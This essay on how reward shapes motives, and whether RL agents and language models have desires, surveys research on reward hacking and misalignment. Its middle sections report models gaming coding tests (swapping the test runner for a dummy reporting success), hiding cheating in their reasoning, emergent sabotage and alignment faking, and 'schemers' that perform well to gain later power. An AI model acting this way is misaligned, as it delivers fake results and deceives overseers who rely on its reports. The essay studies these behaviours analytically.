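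Language models raise a different problem for Turner's argument. They are trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before they receive their first reward. They can therefore produce reasoning such as "the grader will probably want this" from the start of reinforcement learning, and if the answer is rewarded, the update can strengthen that reasoning too. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse such models.

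It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a model cares about the grader or the task, because both motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to separate them by training two copies of a model on matching sets of invented documents, which imply that the grader has opposite preferences. If each copy then does what its own grader supposedly likes, beliefs about the grader must be influencing it. This would still not show that the model wants approval for its own sake, because it may want approval as a means to something else, as an employee may study the boss's tastes only to feed a family.

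### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022, researchers described an agent trained to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end.

The reward function correctly rewarded only getting the coin. But in training, an agent that simply went right earned exactly the same reward as one that sought the coin, so the updates did not favour seeking the coin over going right. Anyone who had watched only the training levels would have said that the agent wanted the coin.

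Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes contrasts it with specification gaming (now often called reward hacking), in which the reward function itself rewards something the programmer didn't want. For example, an agent might get full marks for a program by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes considers people's refusal of addictive drugs the clearest case of goal misgeneralisation.

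In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two large language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks with exploitable tests, and both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. When it could not overwrite a task's tests, it learned to replace the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success.

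The models also cheated more than before on tasks unlike those in training, including a chess game against a strong program, but unevenly. In a maze task, they could have searched the computer for the file containing the reward function. They usually didn't look, but on the few occasions when a model found the file, it exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, without a general drive for reward. That fits the evidence better than a strong desire for reward would, since an agent with such a desire should search hardest in unfamiliar places. But they accept that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent drive, and nearly all of their training tasks involved software.

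### Can a reward function express every goal?

The coin agent failed to learn a goal that its reward function expressed, but other goals might be impossible to express as reward. The reward hypothesis, which goes back to Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) advises researchers to keep the hypothesis but recognise its limits.

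Michael Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. They proved that a standard reward function can capture such a set if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how timing affects preferences.

One of the axioms, completeness, requires a definite ranking of any two outcomes, even if the ranking is a tie. Abel and colleagues doubt that people always have such a ranking. Someone may be unable to say whether a walk on the beach is better than breakfast, worse or exactly as good, or how happiness compares with justice.

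Another axiom, independence, rules out some common attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let u be the reward for $1 million and v the reward for $5 million, and let nothing be worth 0. The first preference requires

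u > 0.10v + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.10v

and the second requires 0.10v > 0.11u. No values of u and v satisfy both. This is the Allais paradox, and it means that a reward function defined on the winnings alone cannot express what these people want.

A defender can reply that such preferences are mistakes, or that the reward should also include the regret of losing a sure million. Adding regret makes the hypothesis fit this case, but if researchers can add any term they need, the hypothesis rules out very little. Completeness is harder to defend as a claim about people. Ben can choose between a hockey game and a friend's birthday, but he may not have ranked them beforehand.

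Even if the hypothesis is true, it is only about which goals a designer could write down as reward. An agent trained on that reward may still fail to adopt the goal, as the coin agent did.

### Pretraining as a counterpart to innate motives

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, resembles an innate motivational prior because it ends before learning from reward begins and affects what that learning produces. Reward can strengthen only what a model does, and pretraining largely determines what it will try.

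Pretraining is more like a learning bias than like either of the other two kinds of innate prior. The reward signal comes from the developers' reward function, not from pretraining. But pretraining may supply something closer to standing desires, since a model that has learned to continue people's sentences has also learned to continue their plans and arguments.

But pretraining is itself a form of learning, and the text it uses was written by people who already had human wants, which is also true in Pope's comparison of brains and language models. Pretraining also reverses the order of events in a child's life. Turner's argument about the genome depends on genes coming before concepts, but a language model has concepts of fairness, cheating and death before its first reward, so reinforcement can act on thoughts involving them from the start. Evidence that language models quickly acquire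 sophisticated motives would therefore be poor evidence that babies can.

Researchers can change a model's prior without changing its rewards, which they can hardly do with a child. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to cheat on programming tests. After this training, the models mentioned those tricks in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%. But they almost never used the tricks without encouragement, much as the rats that knew the lever meant salt did not act on that knowledge when they had no need of salt.

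When the researchers then rewarded the models for passing tests, both sizes of Olmo learned to cheat, but neither size of GPT-OSS did. All four models learned to cheat when the instructions also described the tricks. So the same documents and rewards affected the models differently, as we would expect if earlier training acts as a prior. Unlike the Olmo models, the GPT-OSS models had already been through their developer's full training.

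### The same rewards with different instructions

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks could also misbehave in tests unrelated to programming. According to Golechha and colleagues, the researchers told a model about possible cheats, either in its instructions or through invented documents, then rewarded it on the kind of programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its products. Yudelson and Ivanov list the resulting misbehaviour as sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to share the developers' aims. Researchers call this spread of misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

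According to Yudelson and Ivanov, one remedy that worked was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable while the reward function stays the same. A natural explanation is that a model practises obedience when it cheats with permission and defiance when it cheats without it, and that either habit carries over to other situations.

Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the study with openly available models and found the wider misbehaviour, but not consistently. In the four runs that learned to cheat from documents alone, between 5.7% and 12.8% of answers were misaligned overall. Most of these answers came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model differed only in their random starting conditions, yet one gave misaligned answers on that test 65% of the time and the other 39%.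 Chance events early in training may therefore matter as well as priors. The documents alone had also made two of the four models more misaligned before they received any reward, so reward did not cause the whole effect.

The researchers also compared six versions of the instructions, some encouraging cheating and others forbidding it. The model learned to cheat under all six, and soonest when told to. But the instructions had a less clear effect on its wider behaviour than in Anthropic's study.

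Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment. They had not given their models documents about cheating, and they suggest that such documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. They also tried the opposite of inoculation, telling a model partway through training that cheating was completely unacceptable. Its cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and its behaviour elsewhere hardly changed. A comment on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* quotes OpenAI researchers who similarly found no sign of a malicious character in their model's reasoning when it misbehaved.

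The suggestion about documents is plausible, but the studies also differed in their models, tasks and training methods. A fair test would be to train one model twice on the same tasks, once with the documents and once without. Yudelson and Ivanov's models were capable of the wider change, because both became misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave four smaller models the same 1,461 programming problems and the same rewards, with five sets of instructions ranging from a request to cheat to a ban on cheating. The ban delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. When the models instead learned about ways to cheat from documents, two came to cheat mostly by ending the tests early, and another mostly by changing the file that controls how results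 are reported. In two of the models, the written reasoning hid or disguised nearly all of the cheating, compared with about 30% in the other two.

One model in the study could still identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked. But when told not to cheat, it still used them and described this as preventing reward hacking. A model's account of its motives is therefore weak evidence about what it has learned from reward.

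#### Learning to cheat from honest answers

In these experiments, cheating earned rewards. But in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a model came to cheat more even though its trainers selected only honest answers.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to include a special exception for the faulty test. When the instructions encouraged such exceptions, the model wrote them 28% of the time. The researchers then collected 146 honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and trained the model on them without the instructions that had encouraged cheating.

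On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before. It cheated less when the researchers kept the original instructions in the training examples. The honest answers were the same in both cases, but the reasoning related differently to the instructions. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. With the encouragement removed, the model was learning to think about the tests unprompted.

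This resembles the credit assignment problem in shard theory, since training strengthened the reasoning that led to the answer as well as the answer itself. The effect also depended on how the model behaved before training. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which already cheated often and so had more to learn from the honest answers than from the suspicious reasoning.

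The researchers trained on selected answers instead of using a reward signal, although keeping some answers and discarding the rest is much like giving rewards of 1 and 0. They do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat. Training on the answers with the reasoning removed would show how much the reasoning matters, and if the increase disappeared, the case for their explanation would be much stronger.

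### How reward selects among motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a general account of such results. It treats an agent's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the agent does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that training reinforces. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions the agent believes will bring about a particular outcome.

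Suppose a programming agent earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a model that grades its work. At least three kinds of motivation would earn the maximum:

- The agent wants reward itself, or something very close to it, such as keeping its influence over what the trained system does.
- The agent wants something in the distant future and performs well in training so that it will later have the power to bring it about. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an agent a schemer.
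- The agent has a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering the grader, which together cover everything that earns reward.

An agent that only wants to write correct programs doesn't earn the most reward, because it loses reward whenever a faulty test rejects a correct program. It could still be the most likely result, since training is limited and some motives are more likely than others before it begins. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and the prior.

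In a simplified model, each task multiplies a motive's influence by its chance of earning reward. Suppose the motive to write correct programs starts with 1,000 times as much influence as the motive to pass tests by any means, but earns reward on 90% of tasks while the other earns it on all of them. After 66 tasks the two have about equal influence, because 1,000 × 0.9⁶⁶ is about 1. After 132 tasks, the motive to pass tests is about 1,000 times as strong. If both motives earned reward on every task, training would not change their starting ratio. The coin agent's training was like this last case, since nothing in it separated the coin from the direction.

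Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would earn reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. An early penalty can also stop an agent from trying a cheat again, even one that would earn reward.

The model's weakness is that it depends heavily on priors, which Mallen and Shlegeris can list but not measure. A single general aim may be simpler for a network to store than many narrow ones. There are far more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours scheming. Narrow habits take less reasoning, which favours the mixture. Until someone can weigh these considerations, the model explains why several outcomes are possible but can't predict which will occur.

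One proposed way to tell reward-seeking from scheming is what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer an agent high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it, while a schemer should refuse because it could lose the influence it needs later.

### Comparison with people

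People's motives were also selected, but in two stages. Evolution selected reward functions over many generations, and rewards then strengthen some wants over others within a person's life. At either stage, several motives can do equally well under selection. When sweet food was nearly always nourishing, a taste for sweetness and a concern for nutrition would have led people to the same fruit. Saccharin separates the two motives because it is sweet but not nourishing, much as moving the coin did. Similarly, when Ben's father left, Ben's love of the team could be told apart from his love of being with his father.

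A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that selection left people with motives of different strengths, and that these differences matter more in modern surroundings. For example, highly curious people are more likely to become researchers, and people who seek status are more likely to collect followers online. The paper also concedes that the original model left out reflection, which might be the main source of an advanced agent's motives. Smith defends the same possibility for people, using the example of the voter who changes sides after losing an argument.

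The follow-up also attributes much of human motivation to culture, and expects the same to become true of AI systems as they gain better memory and ways to communicate. Hu and colleagues observed a simple form of this. They showed other models programs that an agent that had learned to cheat had written for different problems. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its own programs after seeing three examples, and in 84.9% after ten. GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1% however many it saw. The experiment didn't reward any of these models for cheating, so those that cheated were copying. Whether a model copied depended on its earlier training, as we would expect if priors matter for imitation too.

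People and artificial agents also differ in what happens after they have learned something. On Byrnes's account, rewards keep correcting a person's wants for life. Developers can stop an agent's training, and after that, missing out on rewards no longer changes its learned tendencies. The coin agent would keep running to the right-hand end of every level even if it never touched a coin again. If such an agent keeps pursuing something after the reward has gone, that is therefore no evidence that it has come to want anything for its own sake, although the same persistence would be informative in Ben or in Allport's sailor.

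## Whether artificial agents trained on reward have desires

An agent can run to the right-hand end of every level without wanting to be there. Whether it wants to depends on what a desire is and on how the agent works. Four artificial systems work differently enough to be worth comparing:

- DQN, a 2015 program that plays Atari games about as well as people do, estimates how much future score each move will bring and makes the move with the highest estimate.
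- AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, looks ahead at possible moves and uses a trained value network to judge the positions they would lead to.
- A released language model has usually been through reinforcement learning, but its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, no longer change.
- A language agent is a language model inside a program that gives it a memory, written goals and a way to act. Park and colleagues built 25 of them in 2023 as the residents of Smallville, a simulated town.

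### What makes a system an agent

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks what separates agents, which have goals, from things that merely have a function, like hearts. A heart can pump well or badly, but it doesn't pursue anything. On Dretske's view, an animal acts when it has learned to respond to an inner state that indicates something about the world. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this condition. But so does AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, even though it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has learned to output "panda" in response to inner activity that indicates a panda.

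Butlin argues that the difference lies in how the two kinds of system learn. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct answer each time and the system's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner receives a reward and a new state, both of which depend on its action, but it is never given the correct action. To do well, it must learn to take some actions for what they make possible later.

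DQN learns this through a version of the temporal-difference rule that gives values to actions:

error = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and a′ is the best action in the next state. Suppose a player can take a coin worth 1, which ends the game, or go through a door to a room with treasure worth 10. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5. Finding the treasure once raises the estimated value of taking it from 0 to 5. The next time the player goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the door's estimated value rises to 2.25. The coin's estimated value can never exceed 1, so the player now chooses the door because it leads to the treasure.

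Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and holds that a system is an agent only if it learned what to do through a process with this sensitivity. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A program trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves isn't an agent either, even if it copies them perfectly.

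A perfect copy of DQN that was never trained is a difficult case for Butlin, because it seems odd that only DQN would have goals if both make the same moves by the same internal calculations. Butlin replies that a system's history determines what counts as success for it, much as natural selection gives the heart its function. He accepts that a replica of an adult human that appeared by chance would not at first be an agent. But history is a better guide to what a system is supposed to do than to what it wants, since a replica of Ben with a dry mouth would walk to the fountain for the same present reasons as Ben.

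A language model that has only learned to predict text isn't an agent by Butlin's standard, because its predictions during training did not affect the text it saw next. Reinforcement learning changes this, since each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons, and AlphaGo may be one of them.

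### The case that language agents have desires

One Smallville resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that, on most leading theories of desire, this resident wanted to hold a party.

Some philosophers think a desire is an inner representation that has the right effects on behaviour. The resident has one, because its memory contains an English sentence about the party that changes what it does. Others think a desire is a disposition to do whatever would bring something about if one's beliefs were true, and the resident behaves this way. A third group attributes desires to anything whose behaviour makes sense as an attempt to satisfy them, and it would be hard to see what the resident's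 many conversations had in common without the goal of a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that simpler reinforcement learners could also have beliefs and desires on many of these theories.

The main exception is the theory that desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. On this theory, artificial systems have no desires if pleasure has to be conscious and they cannot be conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without any pleasure and still want to do what duty requires.

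One objection is that the resident is only a character in a story that the language model is writing. According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply by denying mental states to anything whose every movement is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about that movement. This rules out marionettes and characters in novels, but not the resident, because nobody at Smallville decided what it would say to each neighbour.

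A harder problem is that the written goal may work as an instruction, like the abstract images that experimenters told people to treat as goals. The resident's model reads a sentence about a party and produces a suitable plan. If it does this because training made it good at following descriptions, it wants the party at most as a means, or as one instance of doing what the description requires. Any intrinsic desire would have to be in the model.

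Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focused on language agents rather than bare language models partly because a model's dispositions are often fleeting. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but that the evidence for stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) claims only, about language agents, that the technology exists to create key properties of systems with wellbeing.

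### Butlin's two conditions

In *The agency in language agents* (2024), Butlin accepts that the simulated residents of Smallville are agents, and that they represent their goals more explicitly than animals or ordinary reinforcement learners do. But a state that combines with beliefs to cause action may not be a desire. Radioman, an imagined man, has a state like this that makes him turn on radios, yet he doesn't seem to want them on. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin therefore adds two conditions for desire.

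One requirement is that the system must use the state in practical reasoning. The process that chooses its actions must have the function of finding ones that promote its goals, so that choosing a useless action counts as a failure. A language model's original function was to predict the next word, and it could perform that function perfectly while producing a plausible story about a badly planned party. Butlin regards it as an open question whether training has also given such models the function of working out what to do. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks makes this more likely, because it strengthens reasoning that leads to programs that pass the tests.

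The other condition is that the system must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them compatible. A shared reward signal can do this, and so can reflection. If Ben wants to stay out late and also wants to be alert at work, the same reward system registers the results of acting on each desire, and his frustration pushes him to change one of them. Smallville's designers wrote the residents' goals, and Butlin thinks nothing comparable reshapes them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the goals as able to evolve and the residents as drawing conclusions about their own values, so they and Butlin disagree partly about how the program works.

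Coherent acquisition seems typical of human desire but not necessary for it. Suppose a stroke left Ben with a sudden love of opera that clashed with everything else he cared about. His friends would still say that he wanted to hear opera, however the desire arose. Butlin could reply that Ben's mind will test the new desire against his others, but then the condition applies to minds as a whole and not to each desire.

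Practical reasoning is a better candidate. If Radioman planned his holidays around radios and gave up other things for them, he would look much less like a man with a tic. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a similar idea to separate genuine attraction from compulsion. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it arrives at the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. This account works for the resident's invitations, but it can't show that the resident is attracted to the basic goal, since the resident didn't reach that goal by reasoning about means. Radioman could also reason carefully about how to reach more radios.

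Evidence about coherence in language models is mixed. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said with what they did, and found that the two agreed for some models and in some conditions. In another experiment, the models' answers were generally inconsistent when the researchers varied the test. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that what models treat as good or bad for them is becoming more coherent.

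### How the theories judge the four systems

The theories of desire disagree most about the systems that rely on language:

| Theory of desire | DQN | AlphaGo | Language model with fixed weights | Smallville resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to do what one believes will bring something about | Yes, if its responses to the screen involve beliefs | Yes, it chooses moves it predicts will win | Unclear, because its dispositions vary with the prompt | Yes, it acts on its memories and goals |
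| Treating something as a reward in learning (Arpaly and Schroeder) | Only in training, and only if the scoring system is part of it | Only in training, on the same condition | No, nothing it represents produces a learning signal | No, its written goals produce no learning signal |
| Expecting reward through the reward system (Pober) | Yes, it predicts future score | Yes, it predicts winning | Perhaps, if training left it with such predictions | Not because of its written goals, but perhaps through its model |
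| Pleasure in what one imagines (Smithies) | No, it imagines nothing | Only if judging a position involves pleasure | Only if it can feel pleasure | Only if it can feel pleasure |
| A belief that one has a reason to act (Gregory) | No, it has no idea of a reason | No, it judges positions, not reasons | Perhaps, if its statements about reasons express beliefs | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| A prediction that one acts to make true (Clark) | No, it doesn't act to confirm its forecasts | No, it gives up a forecast when the position changes | Unclear, since it produces words it predicts but need not hold on to a larger outcome | Only if its goals work as predictions |
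| Butlin's two conditions | No, it doesn't reason about what to do | Perhaps, since it searches for winning moves under one reward signal | Depends on what training taught it to do | No, its goals did not form in the right way |

AlphaGo does surprisingly well on this comparison, although few people would say it cares about winning. Its single reward signal leaves it with no conflicting desires to reconcile, so it meets Butlin's coherence condition only trivially. The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* suggests another reason for doubt. It argues that a genuine mind must resemble a volunteer club, whose goals shift when its members change because the members' own motives make up those goals. A corporation, by contrast, goes on seeking profit after it replaces an employee. AlphaGo's parts serve the goal of winning without contributing any motives of their own. But it isn't obvious that the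 parts of Ben's brain have motives either, so this test might also exclude people.

Carruthers's distinction between goals and feeling-based desires may be more useful than a single answer to whether the Smallville resident has desires. The resident has a goal that guides its planning, but nothing in its written list of goals suggests a feeling. If Carruthers is right that the ordinary word "desire" covers both, people who disagree about the resident may partly be using the word differently.

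### Can a system with fixed weights want anything?

On Butlin's account of agency, a system whose weights are fixed after training is still an agent, because it still acts as it does because of how it learned. Fixed weights make it harder to attribute desires to a system on Arpaly and Schroeder's account. They think that to desire something is to be organised so that representing it contributes to a learning signal, and a released model has no such signal.

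If a drug stopped Ben's brain from changing for an hour, he would still be thirsty and would still walk to the fountain. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that his reward system kept sending its signal and that the drug only blocked the signal's effects. They can't say this about the released model, which may never have contained a reward system.

Butlin makes a closely related point in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 talk about experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin explains that in the usual kind of training, the reward changes a network's weights only after the network has produced its output. So the network cannot have used the reward to evaluate what it was processing, and it never receives the reward as an input.

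One could count the training program as part of the agent, as the dopamine system is part of a person. If desire requires a learning signal, this larger system would have desires during training and lose them on release, even if it behaved exactly as before. That is hard to believe, which counts against the requirement.

Researchers have found something like a prediction error inside language models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's solution to a problem into paragraphs and, at each break, estimates the expected reward by having the model finish the solution many times from there. The activity of a small set of neurons reflects the change in this estimate from one paragraph to the next. The researchers call them dopamine neurons, but in a released model their activity doesn't change the weights, so on its own it is not the learning signal that Arpaly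 and Schroeder's theory requires.

A language model might learn from reward within a conversation. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies how models learn by trial and error from rewards that appear in their prompt. Butlin gives a related example, algorithm distillation, in which a network receives a record of its earlier observations, actions and rewards. A reward in that record can change what the network does next while its weights stay the same.

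Still, something has to make the network treat a higher number as better. Sripada argues that a reinforcement learner's reward function must be in place before learning starts, and the same seems true of a network that learns in context. If earlier training taught the network to increase whatever the prompt calls a reward, its most basic aim predates the conversation. If the user's instructions supply the aim, it may last only until the conversation ends. On some theories, learning in context can produce new wants, but it doesn't explain the aim the network started with.

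It may be better to drop the requirement of continued learning. During a game, AlphaGo's value network evaluates possible future positions and changes which moves the program makes, without receiving any reward. Butlin treats this as a possible evaluative state, and sees no reason to think that ongoing reinforcement learning is necessary. DQN's action values seem to Butlin more like feelings of being moved to act, because they come at the end of its processing. None of this shows that either program is conscious, which Butlin also requires for an experience to feel good or bad.

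Pober's theory allows for desires of this kind. A program with a fixed value network is like a Homer who could never find out that Milky Ways were now too sweet for him. He would still have desires, although they would be out of date.

### Evaluative representations in language models

A language model with fixed weights might also represent some options as better than others. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this by having two models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They scored each task by how strongly the model preferred it, then looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the scores. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

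The direction also affected which task Gemma chose. When the researchers weakened it for one task and strengthened it for the other, Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time, compared with about 99% when they did the reverse. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The method did not produce a similar effect in Qwen, so the evidence that the representation causes choices comes only from Gemma.

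To test whether the direction tracked how much the model favoured a task or only the task's subject, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. The direction normally gave harmless tasks higher scores than harmful ones. With the evil character, this order reversed, but it did not reverse in the scores from a comparison program that encoded the text. This is good evidence that Gemma represents how favourable a task is to the character it is playing. On Haas's theory, which identifies desiring something with attributing value to it, such a representation is a strong candidate for a desire.

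It is much less clear that reward produced this effect. Butlin says in his talk that it seems to come more from modelling characters than from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* also suggests this. The researchers trained models on mazes with rewards and punishments, then extracted the internal pattern that went with punishment. Strengthening this pattern made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse requests and express uncertainty, even if they had never seen a maze. The results largely held when the researchers used supervised training instead of reward. Reinforcement learning seems to have made use of a distinction between good and bad that the models already had.

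If these representations are desires, language models may have acquired much of what wanting requires by learning to predict human text, before receiving any reward. It is also unclear whether the desires would belong to the model or to the character it plays. Gilg and colleagues think characters are better candidates than models for having interests, because having interests seems to require broadly consistent preferences. Gemma's weights can produce a preference for harmless tasks or for harmful ones, and a few lines of instructions determine which is active. Ben's desires also change, for example when he gets hungry, but a short note asking him to play a fan of the other team would not make him want Columbus to lose.
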